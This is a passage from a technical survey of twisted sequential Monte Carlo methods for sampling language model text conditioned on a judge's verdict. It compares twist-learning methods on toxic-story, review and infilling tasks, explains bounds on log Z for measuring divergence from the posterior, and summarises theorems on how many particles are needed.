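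They also tested two ways to fine-tune a model q toward the posterior σ without a twist. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes the forward KL, KL(σ‖q), by raising the probability of posterior samples, as in ordinary language model training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, minimizes the reverse KL, KL(q‖σ), and learns only from the model's own samples.

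For each twist, Zhao and colleagues tested the twisted model as a sampler without weights or resampling. They used bounds on log Z to estimate the divergences below. Lower values are better.

| Method | Toxic stories, forward | Toxic stories, reverse | Reviews, forward | Reviews, reverse | Infilling, forward | Infilling, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 8.87 | 23.93 |
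| Soft Q-learning | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 14.96 | 31.35 |
| SIXO | 1.98 | 1.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 7.43 | 20.34 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 3.24 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 19.85 | 60.93 |
| DPG | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 4.90 | 13.27 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 14.07 | 19.37 |

A forward KL of 1.07 means the sampler gives a typical posterior story about a third of its correct probability, since e^1.07 is 2.9. For comparison, the base model's forward KL is the average of log φ over the posterior, minus log Z. Kim and colleagues, who used the same story model, opening and judge, found that Z was 0.99% and that posterior stories had an average φ of 0.378. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so the base model's forward KL is at most log(0.378/0.0099), or 3.6, if the stories in the two experiments have similar lengths. All six methods have forward KLs well below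 this bound.

On toxic stories, CTL had the lowest forward KL and PPO the lowest reverse KL, which matches the divergence each method minimizes. CTL's forward KL was only 0.05 lower than DPG's, with reported uncertainties of 0.02 for CTL and 0.03 for DPG. On reviews, CTL had the lowest forward and reverse KL. PPO's results there varied widely, with an uncertainty of 0.31 on its reverse KL of 1.04.

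The order was reversed on infilling, where DPG did best by a wide margin in both directions. Its loss contains only an average over the posterior, which exact samples estimate without systematic error. CTL also needs an average over π_t, which it still has to approximate with weighted prefixes. SIXO, whose negatives are exact draws from the base model, did somewhat better than CTL. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be preferable when exact posterior samples are available and CTL when they are not.

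They give no comparable explanation for CTL's lead with approximate positives. CTL may do better because it can take its positives and negatives from the same batch, so chance errors in the two averages partly cancel. If a batch contains only texts that start with B, CTL leaves the twist for A unchanged, while DPG makes A slightly less likely.

FUDGE probably did poorly on infilling because the probabilities it has to predict are so small. If each of the 10 required tokens has a probability of 0.25, the passage has a probability of about one in a million. Predicting one in ten thousand instead raises the classification loss by less than 0.0001, but it makes the prefix a hundred times too likely relative to others. CTL and soft Q-learning work with ratios or logarithms, so this kind of error raises their losses much more.

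This result comes from small, old models and short texts. GPT-2 Medium dates from 2019, and TinyStories-33M writes only simple children's stories. The comparison also leaves out one advantage of twists, which is that they supply scores for comparing different prefixes. A DPG model can replace the twisted model as a proposal, but it does not supply these scores, so resampling would still need a twist.

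### Learning when nothing passes

Learning the twist functions runs into a cold-start problem when a pass/fail judge rarely passes completions from the base model. If one completion in 100,000 passes, a batch of 100 contains a pass only 0.1% of the time. In the other batches, every completion fails. CTL and DPG then have no positive samples, because every weight is zero. FUDGE learns to predict failure for every prefix, which is almost always correct but doesn't help rank prefixes. Soft Q-learning sets the same target for every finished text.

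A single sample that passes by chance can be enough to start learning. Training on it raises the twist values of its prefixes, so similar texts become more common in the next batch, and some of those pass too. Zhao and colleagues used approximate positives successfully in the previous section's toxic-story experiment, despite its strict threshold.

A graded score makes early training easier because it distinguishes among failures. If φ is the classifier's probability, a story rated 2% toxic has 200 times the weight of one rated 0.01%, even though neither would pass a strict threshold. To compare losses, Zhao and colleagues replaced the threshold with this probability, which gives a smoother signal.

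#### Self-distillation

However, the probability itself is a weak condition. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, average toxicity rose from 0.010 for the base model to only 0.378 for the posterior. Raising the probability to the tenth power increased the average to 0.913, but rejection sampling then accepted only 0.06% of stories.

To handle this harder target, they change the base model between rounds of training. They train a twist with CTL, generate stories with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and fine-tune the base model on those stories. This step is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own steered outputs. They then train a new twist for the fine-tuned model, which produces toxic stories more often and so provides more useful samples.

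Changing the base model would also change the posterior, so they adjust the judge's function to compensate. In round m, with p_m as the current model, they use

φ_m(s) = p(s)φ(s) / p_m(s)

The product p_m(s)φ_m(s) still equals p(s)φ(s), so the target remains σ. In the two-word example, suppose the refined model writes "A good" 20% of the time, "B good" 60% and failing texts 20%. Conditioning this model on the judge's original function φ would give A a 25% share. The adjusted function φ_m is 0.08/0.20 = 0.4 for "A good" and 0.12/0.60 = 0.2 for "B good", which restores A's share to the correct 40%.

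Kim and colleagues used 100 particles in training and 50 in testing. With each round, the average toxicity and the variety of the stories moved closer to those of exact posterior samples. Both came closer than they did with two standard fine-tuning methods, direct preference optimization and group relative policy optimization. Later rounds also needed fewer particles to reach a given toxicity.

The divergences are less encouraging. The forward KL between the posterior and the twisted model fell from 7.971 to 7.030 after one round of self-distillation, but only to 7.016 after a second. The bound used above also applies to the base model. With an acceptance rate of 0.06% and an average toxicity of 0.913, its forward KL is at most log(0.913¹⁰/0.0006), or about 6.5. Assuming natural logarithms throughout, all three twisted models were further from the posterior than the base model by this measure.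 They produced toxic stories far more often, but they must have given very low probability to some of the stories in the posterior.

#### Raising the threshold in stages

Training can also approach a rare outcome through a series of easier ones. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by raising a threshold on a classifier's score in stages. If one in ten of the current sampler's texts exceeds the next threshold, a batch of 100 contains about ten positive samples. Five such stages lead to an outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁵ under the base model.

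A curriculum of this kind needs a score that rises as text gets closer to passing. A toxicity classifier provides one, but a proof checker that only accepts or rejects does not. Text that passes the intermediate thresholds must also resemble text that passes the final one. If mildly toxic stories mostly contain insults while the most toxic ones contain threats, the early stages would train the twist to favor the wrong words.

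#### Mathematical reasoning

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by two weaknesses of verifiers, the models that score a language model's solutions. Verifiers often need many sampled solutions to work well, and training a good one often requires labels for individual steps, which are expensive to collect.

A twist guides sampling while solutions are still unfinished, and it can be trained using only the correctness of final answers. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, a batch of 32 attempts almost always includes a correct one. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 99.7% of such batches contain no correct solutions for the twist to learn from. A twist trained on many problems could still help with the hard ones, but only if the signs of a promising solution on easier problems also apply to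 them.

#### Sampling without a trained twist

Another response is to avoid training. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw every token from the base model and periodically sort the prefixes into groups. They sort by a score for the prefix or by the base model's internal vectors, which can indicate early whether a response will be unsafe. They then give each group about the same number of continuations while keeping its total weight unchanged.

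Suppose eight of ten texts begin with A and two begin with B. With equal groups, five begin with A and have a weight of 0.16 each, and five begin with B and have a weight of 0.04 each. The expected number of passing texts rises from 2 to 3.5, and the expected estimate of Z is still 5 × 0.16 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.20.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any grouping. Its variance is lower when prefixes in the same group have similar chances of passing, so the method needs only a rough sorting of prefixes, not the values of ψ*. The same samples can also be reused for a different threshold, whereas a proposal trained for one definition of the event may fail for another. But like any method that uses the base model as its proposal, this one relies on chance to sample promising tokens.

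## Measuring the distance from the posterior

A sampler can be far from the posterior even if every completion it returns passes the judge. In the extreme case, it returns the same passing completion every time. If φ is a graded score, a very high average can even indicate a mismatch. In the toxicity experiment of Kim and colleagues, stories from the posterior averaged 0.378, so a sampler that averaged 0.95 would be drawing from a different distribution.

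KL divergences can detect a sampler that always writes the same completion. Let ρ be the posterior probability of that completion. The sampler's reverse KL is −log ρ, and its forward KL is infinite. Xun and colleagues give these scores to any method that rarely passes the judge, and they cap each completion's log-ratio at 50 to keep the forward KL finite. The capped value is ρ log ρ + 50(1 − ρ). For a sampler that always writes "B good" in the two-word example, ρ is 0.6 and the capped forward KL is 19.7. On real text, ρ is so small that the capped value rounds to 50.

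Reading a varied set of outputs would not show whether a sampler is close to the posterior either. Xun and colleagues also tested a sampler that returns a random sample from a stored set of exact posterior samples. Its capped forward KL was exactly 50, because the stored set contained none of the posterior samples they had held out for scoring.

### What each divergence needs

Substituting σ(s) = p(s)φ(s)/Z into the two definitions gives

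KL(q‖σ) = average under q of log [q(s) / (p(s)φ(s))] + log Z

KL(σ‖q) = average under σ of log [p(s)φ(s) / q(s)] − log Z

Both formulas require each completion's probability under the base model and under the sampler, the judge's score, and an estimate of Z. Reverse KL averages over the sampler's own completions, but forward KL needs exact posterior samples. For the twisted model with ψ(A) = 0.3, the average is 1.754 for reverse KL and −1.461 for forward KL. Adding log Z = −1.609 to the first gives a reverse KL of 0.145, and subtracting it from the second gives a forward KL of 0.148.

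If the estimate of Z is 10% too high, the reverse KL comes out about 0.10 too high and the forward KL about 0.10 too low. The error cancels in their sum, the symmetrized KL, and in the difference between two samplers' KLs when both are measured in the same direction on the same target. Zhao and colleagues therefore used one shared estimate of log Z for all the methods they compared on a task, so an error in it could not affect the ranking.

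The KL estimates averaged over 2,000 texts from each sampler and 2,000 exact posterior samples. Collecting the exact samples took several hours for the toxic stories. The 95% confidence intervals were generally between 0.05 and 0.10. CTL's forward KL on that task was 0.05 lower than DPG's, a difference no larger than this uncertainty, although using the same exact samples for both methods would cancel part of the uncertainty.

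These formulas work for a twisted model used alone, because q(s) is a product of next-token probabilities. They do not work directly for a particle sampler, because the probability that it returns a given text is a sum over every set of K particles that could contain the text. With two particles and two possible first words, the sum has three cases, but with hundreds of particles and a real vocabulary it is too large to compute. Bounds on log Z make it possible to avoid computing this sum.

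### The lower bound

Since the particle estimate Ẑ equals Z on average and the logarithm is concave, the average of log Ẑ cannot exceed log Z:

average of log Ẑ ≤ log (average of Ẑ) = log Z

With ψ(A) = 0.3 and two particles, the average of log Ẑ is −1.690, which is 0.081 below log Z.

A single run's estimate of log Z can be too high, but seldom by much. Since Ẑ is never negative and averages to Z, it exceeds 20 times Z in fewer than 5% of runs, but there is no similar limit on how often it is far too small.

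Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) explain in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* why an upper bound is harder to find than a lower bound. A lower bound only requires finding some of the probability, while an upper bound requires showing that there is no more elsewhere. An exact posterior sample helps because it can come from a region that the sampler has missed. Grosse and colleagues run a sampler backward from such a sample, through a series of distributions that leads from the posterior to a simpler one.

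### Planting an exact sample

Zhao and colleagues adapted this idea to particles. They plant one exact posterior sample among the K particles and keep it there throughout the run:

1. Assign the planted text to a random slot among the K.
2. At each token, extend the particle in that slot with the planted text's own next token. Extend the other K − 1 particles from the proposal, and weight all K as usual.
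3. When resampling, copy the planted prefix into a newly chosen random slot. Fill the other slots by the usual weighted draws from all K particles, which may produce further copies of the planted prefix.
4. After the last token, compute log Ẑ as usual. Average it over many runs, each with a fresh exact sample.

In the two-word example with two particles, the planted text starts with A 40% of the time. The other particle comes from the twisted model, so it starts with A two thirds of the time. Planting changes how often each pair occurs:

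| First words | Ordinary runs | Planted runs | Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.444 | 0.267 | 0.12 |
| One of each | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.24 |
| Both B | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.36 |

In every row, the planted probability divided by the ordinary one equals Ẑ/Z. The first row, for instance, gives 0.267/0.444 = 0.6 = 0.12/0.20. Zhao and colleagues prove that this holds for any run R, including all its tokens and resampling choices:

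Ẑ(R) / Z = planted(R) / ordinary(R)

Taking logarithms and averaging over each kind of run gives

average of log Ẑ over ordinary runs = log Z − KL(ordinary‖planted)

average of log Ẑ over planted runs = log Z + KL(planted‖ordinary)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the first average is a lower bound on log Z and the second is an upper bound. In the example, the upper bound is −1.531.

### From the gap to the returned text

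Subtracting the two averages shows that the gap between the bounds, 0.159 in the example, is the symmetrized KL divergence between ordinary and planted runs. An ordinary run returns one text, drawn at the end. Its counterpart in a planted run is the planted text, which follows the posterior exactly. By the data processing inequality, discarding the rest of the run cannot increase a KL divergence, so the symmetrized KL between the returned text's distribution and the posterior is at most the gap.

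Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams derived this limit for reverse KL. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) extended it to both directions of KL, so a small gap also rules out a large forward KL.

In the two-word example we can calculate both the gap and the quantity it limits. The sampler in the table uses the twisted model as its proposal and does not resample between the words.

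| ψ(A) | Particles | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Actual symmetrized KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −1.75 | −1.46 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 2 | −1.69 | −1.53 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | −1.63 | −1.59 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 10 | −1.96 | −1.06 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The last row is the earlier example of a sampler that misses most texts starting with A despite a high effective sample size. The gap shows the error because 40% of the planted texts start with A and have weights of about 12, while the B texts have weights of about 0.12.

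The gap equals the actual divergence when there is one particle, but it can be much larger with more particles, since the two kinds of run may differ in ways that hardly affect the returned text. With ten particles and ψ(A) = 0.3, the gap is about nine times the actual divergence.

The gap also bounds the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(KL/2), with the KL taken in either direction. The smaller of the two KLs is at most half the gap, so the distance is at most half the square root of the gap. A gap of 0.01 guarantees a distance of at most 0.05, but a gap of 1 only guarantees one of at most 0.5. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams consider bounds that agree to within about 1 accurate enough for estimating log Z when comparing statistical models, but a gap of that size is too large to show that a sampler is faithful.

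The guarantee covers one text from each run, so several texts from the same run may be nearly identical even when the gap is tiny.

### Where the exact samples come from

For some conditions, exact samples are almost free. As in training, we can draw a completion s from the base model and then an outcome o, such as a star rating, from the judge's probabilities for s. This works because there are two ways to write the chance of obtaining a particular pair:

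p(s) × P(o | s) = P(o) × σ(s | o)

The right-hand side describes drawing the outcome first and then a completion from the posterior for that outcome. The two procedures produce pairs with the same distribution, so s is an exact posterior sample for the outcome it is paired with. Zhao and colleagues used this to evaluate infilling, with one exact sample per passage.

But if we want one particular verdict, we have to discard every pair with a different one, which is ordinary rejection sampling. Exact samples therefore require the most computation for the rare verdicts that motivate the method.

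Simulated outcomes may also be easier than the ones a user cares about, because the base model wrote them itself, and a passage written by a person may fit the model poorly. Grosse, Ancha and Roy faced the same problem with statistical models, where the bounds are rigorous only for simulated data. They fit the model's settings to the real data, simulate new data with those settings, measure the sampler's accuracy on the simulated data, and check that the sampler behaves similarly on real and simulated data. A comparable check for infilling would be whether the lower bound rises with the number of particles in the same way for human-written passages as for simulated ones. Passing such a check makes the simulated results more credible but doesn't guarantee that they hold for real outcomes.

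When no exact sample is available, planting one of the sampler's own outputs instead can invalidate the upper bound. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams warn that approximate samples can do this to bounds of this kind if the sampler has missed an important region. In the last row of the table, planting returned texts instead of exact ones would lower the supposed upper bound from −1.06 to −1.84, below the true log Z of −1.61. The gap would shrink to 0.12 and make the sampler look fairly good, although the actual symmetrized KL is 0.81.

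Even exact samples can give misleading results if there are too few of them. With the same poor twist, log Ẑ averages 0.31 when the planted text starts with A and −1.97 when it starts with B. Four planted texts all start with B 13% of the time, and the two bounds then appear to agree. Zhao and colleagues used 20 runs for each point in their toxic-story experiment, and each run used a randomly chosen exact sample. Twenty samples would have an 82% chance of missing a region that holds 1% of the posterior's probability.

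For one harder target, the toxicity classifier's probability raised to the tenth power, Zhao and colleagues treated exact samples as unavailable and gave no upper bound. Instead, they showed a coherent children's story that the classifier rated about 88% toxic. The story shows that the sampler can produce such text, but it is little evidence of the sampler's distribution. Rejection sampling is still valid for this target because the tenth power of a probability is also a probability, and Kim and colleagues later used it for a target of this form.

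Rejection sampling produces exact samples, and its acceptance rate is an unbiased estimate of Z. With 500 accepted samples, the standard error is about 4.5% of Z, or 0.045 in log Z. This estimate makes the bounds unnecessary for measuring a twisted or fine-tuned model whose probabilities are easy to compute. The bounds remain useful for a particle sampler, because its output probabilities are hard to compute.

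### When the sampler is poor

A small gap is strong evidence that a sampler is good, but a large gap may only mean that the bound is loose. A sampler with a gap of 8 may therefore return texts closer to the posterior than one with a gap of 5.

For a rare pass/fail verdict, the size of the gap can be arbitrary. For example, when no story sampled from the base model passed, the lower bound near −36 came from the 10⁻¹⁶ that Zhao and colleagues had added to the judge's function. Adding 10⁻⁸ instead would have put the bound near −18 without changing the sampler's behavior. Such a gap shows only that the sampler failed to find passing texts.

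We can still evaluate a poor sampler accurately if we can compute its output probabilities, because the estimate of Z can come from a better sampler. On infilling, Zhao and colleagues estimated log Z using only DPG, the method with the lowest divergences, with 500 samples per passage, and used that estimate to evaluate every method. Evaluation is hard when no available sampler gives tight bounds on log Z for the outcome.

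### Estimates from a sampler's own draws

One can estimate forward KL without exact samples by reweighting the sampler's own texts with their importance weights. Xun and colleagues note that the papers on two earlier fine-tuning methods estimated divergences using the sampler's own texts, and that such estimates can miss kinds of text the sampler rarely produces.

This can fail badly for the twisted model with ψ(A) = 0.001. Many of its batches of ten contain only "B good". In those batches, every weight and the estimate of Z are 0.121, so both estimated KLs are exactly 0. The true values are 1.34 for forward KL and 0.47 for reverse KL.

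We could detect the problem with an independent value of Z. If we know that Z is 0.20, the same ten texts give a reverse KL of log(0.20/0.121) = 0.50, close to the correct value. We can also infer from the shortfall in Ẑ that about 40% of the passing probability is missing, but not which texts it belongs to.

Agreement between several samplers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since they may all miss the same region. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams report the statistician Iain Murray's observation that very different algorithms can give nearly the same estimate with high confidence and all be far from the truth.

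### Stores of exact samples and tasks with known answers

One alternative is to generate exact samples once and let many researchers reuse them. Xun and colleagues did this for their benchmark, which draws on one billion labeled responses and reserves 250 exact samples per task for scoring. Other researchers can add a behavior by searching the same responses for a new pattern, without running the model again.

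However, brute force becomes impractical when passing responses are very rare. If a response passes with probability 10⁻⁸, collecting 500 passing responses would require 50 billion responses to each prompt. Xun and colleagues limited the computation by using a model with 0.8 billion parameters and stopping each response after 50 tokens, so the results may not carry over to large models and long texts. KL values are also hard to compare across lengths because the divergence adds up over tokens. An error that contributes 0.05 per token gives a KL of 1 over 20 tokens and a KL of 20 over 400 tokens.

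The other alternative is to construct a task with a known posterior. In one experiment by Golowich and colleagues, the base model and the target differ only in their prompts, so drawing an exact sample takes no more computation than generating an ordinary response. Simple artificial models, such as the random strings of letters that Rohatgi and colleagues used, even allow exact calculation of every probability.

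The chi-squared divergence, which Golowich and colleagues use in their theoretical guarantee, is difficult to estimate even on such tasks. It averages the ratio of two probabilities instead of the ratio's logarithm, so a few rare texts with very large ratios can dominate it. In the example with ψ(A) = 0.001, "A good" is 60 times more likely under the posterior than under the twisted model, and it accounts for almost all of the chi-squared divergence of 23.5. Golowich and colleagues reported KL on their constructed task because estimating chi-squared would have taken too many samples.

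Constructed tasks are most useful for checking an evaluation method or finding errors in a program. Grosse, Ancha and Roy used small examples to check their bound on the symmetrized KL divergence and found that it was often close to the true value. But a problem simple enough to solve exactly may also be unusually easy to sample, so success on it is weak evidence that a sampler will work on ordinary text conditioned on a rare outcome.

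## How errors in the twist affect the samples

The bounds on log Z show how far a sampler is from the posterior after it has run. Convergence theorems predict this distance in advance from the number of particles and the size of the twist's errors. Golowich and colleagues prove such a theorem for the simplest version of the method, which draws tokens from the base model and resamples after every token.

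### The guarantee

The theorem limits how much a single token can matter and how wrong the twist can be. The token limit is the constant C from the earlier bound for perfect twists, the most by which one token can multiply the chance of a pass. For every prefix h and next token x,

ψ*(hx) ≤ C ψ*(h)

C can be small even when a pass is rare. Along a passing completion, the chance of a pass rises from Z to 1. If Z is 10⁻⁵ and the chance rises by the same factor at each of 100 tokens, that factor is only 1.12. C is large when a single unlikely token determines the verdict. For example, if a swear word guarantees a pass and the chance of a pass just before it is 1%, C is at least 100.

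The limit on the twist's errors applies to the chi-squared divergence between σ_t, the posterior's distribution over prefixes of length t, and π_t, the intermediate target that the learned twist defines. Golowich and colleagues show that it equals

χ²(σ_t‖π_t) = (average of ψ/ψ* under σ_t) × (average of ψ*/ψ under σ_t) − 1

In the two-word example with ψ(A) = 0.3, the twist is three times too high for 40% of the posterior and correct for the rest. The two averages are 1.8 and 0.733, so the divergence is 0.32. If the twist were three times too high for every prefix, the divergence would be 0, because a common factor does not affect the sampler. Earlier analyses typically assumed that ψ/ψ* stays within fixed limits for every prefix. This analysis allows the twist to be badly wrong on a few prefixes if they are rare enough that both averages stay moderate.

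If the divergence is at most D at every length, the total variation distance between the returned text's distribution and the posterior is at most

T √(C(1 + D)/K)

By this bound, halving the error takes four times as many particles, and so does doubling the length of the text.

### Where the bound comes from

The proof starts from the estimate Ẑ. As shown earlier, if we multiply each run's chance of returning a text s by that run's Ẑ, the average is exactly p(s)φ(s). If Ẑ equaled Z in every run, the returned text would therefore follow the posterior. When Ẑ varies, the total variation distance is at most

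(average of |Ẑ − Z|) / (2Z)

For the two-particle sampler with ψ(A) = 0.3, whose Ẑ was 0.12, 0.24 or 0.36, this limit is 0.178. The actual distance is 0.156.

It remains to show that Ẑ stays close to Z. Let Ẑ_t be the product of the average incremental weights up to length t, and define

M_t = Ẑ_t × (weighted average of ψ*(h)/ψ(h) over the particles)

M_t equals Z before the first token and Ẑ after the last token, when the twist is the judge's function. The ratio ψ*/ψ cancels the twist's errors on average, so M_t is a martingale, meaning that whatever particles the sampler has at one step, the expected value of M at the next step is its current value. M changes only through the random draws of tokens and the random choice of which particles to copy during resampling.

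Golowich and colleagues show that the average size of one such movement is at most Z√(C(1 + D)/K). This limit depends on C because a single token can raise ψ* by a factor of C, and on D because a few particles with underestimated twists can account for much of M. Adding up T movements gives the bound.

### Two million particles

Suppose the twist is perfect, so that D = 0, and that C = 2 and T = 100. For a total variation distance of at most 0.1, the theorem requires 100√(2/K) ≤ 0.1, so K must be at least 2,000,000.

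Much of this number comes from simplifications in the proof. The stated theorem drops the factor of 1/2 in the inequality for Ẑ, and restoring it reduces K to 500,000. The proof also adds the sizes of the 100 movements as if they all went in the same direction. With a perfect twist, we can add their variances instead. At each step, the average incremental weight has mean 1 and variance at most (C − 1)/K. The variance of Ẑ/Z is therefore at most (1 + 1/K)¹⁰⁰ − 1, and about 2,550 particles are enough.

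This shortcut can fail badly when the twist is imperfect. Golowich and colleagues construct a problem with C = 2 and D of at most 2 in which the variance of Ẑ_t reaches at least (2^(T/2) − 2)/K, or about 10¹⁵/K for 100 tokens. One opening has a tiny probability, but its twist doubles with every token for the first half of the text and then falls back. Runs that draw this opening have very large intermediate estimates, which inflate the variance. These runs are so rare that they barely affect the average size of the deviation, so the proof uses that average instead of the variance.

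A few extreme errors can also make D very large. If the twist is a million times too low on prefixes that hold 1% of the posterior, D is about 10,000. A second version of the theorem treats such prefixes as lost. For any chosen M, it bounds the distance by T√(MC/K) plus, for each length, the posterior probability of prefixes whose share under π_t is too low by a factor of M or more. In the example, these prefixes add only 0.01 to the bound if they occur at a single length. The bound gains another term for every other length where such prefixes exist, and more particles do not reduce these terms unless M also rises.

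Two million particles are sufficient in the worst case, but the theorem does not show that any real task needs so many. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* combined the predictions of several models or prompts, and in its tests the quality of the approximation leveled off at about 10 to 25 particles. It measured quality by the average of log Ẑ, which can also level off when nearly every run misses the same part of the posterior.

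### A perfect twist is not enough

Some dependence on length is unavoidable when the base model is the proposal. Golowich and colleagues prove this with a base model that writes fair random bits. In one version of their example, each 0 in a text halves the probability that the judge passes it. Each bit is then 1 with probability 2/3 under the posterior. The optimal twist is multiplied by 4/3 after a 1 and by 2/3 after a 0, so C = 2 is more than enough.

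With two particles, both draw a 0 a quarter of the time, so resampling has no 1 to copy. Both draw a 1 another quarter of the time. In the remaining half of cases, resampling picks the 1 with probability 2/3. The share of 1s is therefore 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 58.3%, compared with 66.7% under the posterior. The same shortfall occurs independently at every token, so the distance from the posterior is easy to calculate. The table uses normal approximations.

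| Particles | Share of 1s | Total variation, 100 tokens | Total variation, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 58.3% | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 66.5% | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The shortfall per token is roughly 0.15/K. Over T tokens it lowers the expected number of 1s by 0.15T/K, while the number of 1s naturally varies by about √T. The distance therefore grows as √T/K, and K has to grow as √T to keep the distance constant. Keeping it at 0.1 takes about 13 particles for 100 tokens and 125 for 10,000.

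The upper bound of two million particles also applies to this problem, where 13 are enough, so the bound can be too high by a factor of more than 100,000. A less favorable problem might need far more than 13. Golowich and colleagues leave open how the required number depends on length, and whether the error generally falls as 1/K, as in this example, or as 1/√K, as in their bound.

A single particle drawn from the twisted model has no error here, since it writes a 1 with probability exactly 2/3 at each step.

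### Rejection instead of resampling

The rejection variant described earlier avoids this shortfall. Ordinary resampling divides each particle's weight by the total weight, so a particle's chance of survival depends on the tokens sampled for the others. With rejection, the tokens kept after a given prefix follow the twisted model regardless of the other particles.

Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is then at most

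(1/√K) × sum over t of √χ²(σ_t‖π_t)

The earlier factor 1 + D is now just D, so the error is zero when the twist is perfect, even for K = 1. If the divergence is at most ε² at every length, the bound is εT/√K. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, 100 particles guarantee a distance of at most 0.1, while the bound for ordinary resampling with C = 2 requires two million particles for the same guarantee.

The variant keeps an extension with probability ψ(hx)/(ηψ(h)), so η must be at least the largest factor by which the twist can rise in one token. The expected number of base-model draws is at most about KTη, which is 20,000 in this case if η = 2.

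When one pass of the network scores the whole vocabulary, the sampler can draw from the twisted model directly and resample with the weights N(h)/ψ(h). Golowich and colleagues analyze this version together with the restarts that correct for a low Ẑ. If every twist value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimal one, and ε is small, the number of particles needed grows only as Tε², apart from logarithmic factors. This fits the result of Rohatgi and colleagues that the error of token reweighting can grow as ε√T, the square root of Tε². While ε√T is small, one text drawn from the twisted model may be accurate enough, but larger values require more particles.

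### Choosing survivors without looking ahead

The previous guarantees weaken as the twist's errors grow, and a limit remains whatever weights are chosen. Golowich and colleagues call a particle method myopic if it chooses survivors at length t using only the twist values of prefixes up to that length. Ordinary resampling and the rejection variant are both myopic.

Even when C = 2 and the twists are always within a factor of e³, or about 20, of the optimal values, no myopic method with at most log T / (4 log log T) particles succeeds on all problems with sufficiently long texts. For any such method, there is at least one problem where some set of texts has at least half of the posterior probability, but the method returns a text from that set with probability below T^(−1/5). The total variation distance between the method's output distribution and the posterior is then more than 1/3.

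The proof builds on the delayed twist of Rohatgi and colleagues, which takes each bit into account only after the sampler has written the next one. Suppose the posterior favors a secret value for each bit. A single particle must choose each bit before the twist gives any information about it, so it picks the favored value only half the time.

Two particles could carry one copy of each value until the twist reveals which is better. The construction prevents this by lengthening the delay and placing inside it a complete problem on which one particle fails. If the particles keep different values, each branch has only one particle for the inner problem, which is not enough. If they share a value, it was chosen without information about which is better. Repeating the block many times makes the failures add up. Placing this two-particle problem inside a still longer delay makes three particles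 fail, and so on. The text needed to make K particles fail has about K^(4K) tokens.

The lower bound is tiny at realistic lengths. The formula gives 0.9 particles for 1,000 tokens and 1.3 for a million, and reaches 2 only at about 2 × 10¹¹ tokens. The theorem shows that no fixed number of particles is enough at every length, but it does not rule out that a handful is enough for any text a language model would write. The best guarantee for twists with errors of this size uses restarts and requires far more particles than the lower bound, with a number that grows slightly faster than T.

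The theorem does not cover methods that look ahead before dropping a particle, or methods that backtrack, which can delete tokens once later twist values are known. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) describes a particle method with lookahead, though its target is a power of the base model's distribution rather than the distribution conditioned on a judge's verdict. After each block of tokens, it generates short continuations of the particles whose ranking is unclear and uses them to decide which particles to keep. These continuations are much shorter than a block, so they would miss information that arrives after a longer delay, as in the construction above.

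A small network can replace the continuations to save computation, by predicting the selection scores from the base model's internal vector. This network is a twist function of the current prefix, so the method becomes myopic again. The network could still help, because training on continuations may produce a more accurate twist.

### Errors in the recursion

C and D both involve the optimal twist, which is unknown for real tasks. Zhu and Lu instead state their conditions in terms of the learned twist alone:

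- One more token never multiplies or divides the twist by more than L.
- At every unfinished prefix, ψ(h)/N(h) lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε, where N(h) is the average twist one token later.

The number ε bounds the Bellman error. A sampler that uses the twisted model already computes N(h)/ψ(h) as its incremental weight, which gives the error on the prefixes it visits but not on the rest. The limit L also requires twists to be nonzero. A pass/fail judge satisfies it only if failing texts receive a small positive score, and the smaller that score is, the larger L may have to be.

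For a total variation distance of at most δ, Zhu and Lu prove that the following numbers of particles are enough:

Base model as proposal: K ≥ L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

Twisted model as proposal: K ≥ ((1 + ε)⁴ − 1) T² (1 + ε)^(6T) / (2δ)

They also show that the distribution of a single text from the twisted model, without any correction, is at a distance of at most 2Tε from the target distribution. The table gives the values for T = 100, L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

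| Bellman error ε | Particles, base model | Particles, twisted model | Limit on the error of a single text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 43,000 | 135 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 58,000 | 365 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 million | 795,000 | none |

With a perfect twist, this bound gives 32,000 particles, fewer than the two million from the other theorem, because it grows as T/δ instead of T²/δ². But L = 2 is a stricter condition than C = 2 because it also limits how far the twist can fall.

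In the second row, the particle theorem requires 135 particles to guarantee an accuracy that is already guaranteed for a single text. Zhu and Lu explain that resampling several particles adds random variation, whereas a single particle has only the bias from its twist. They conclude that particle sampling may not beat a single text when the twist is this accurate and K is small compared with T. This comparison is between two upper bounds, so it does not prove that a few particles do worse than one.

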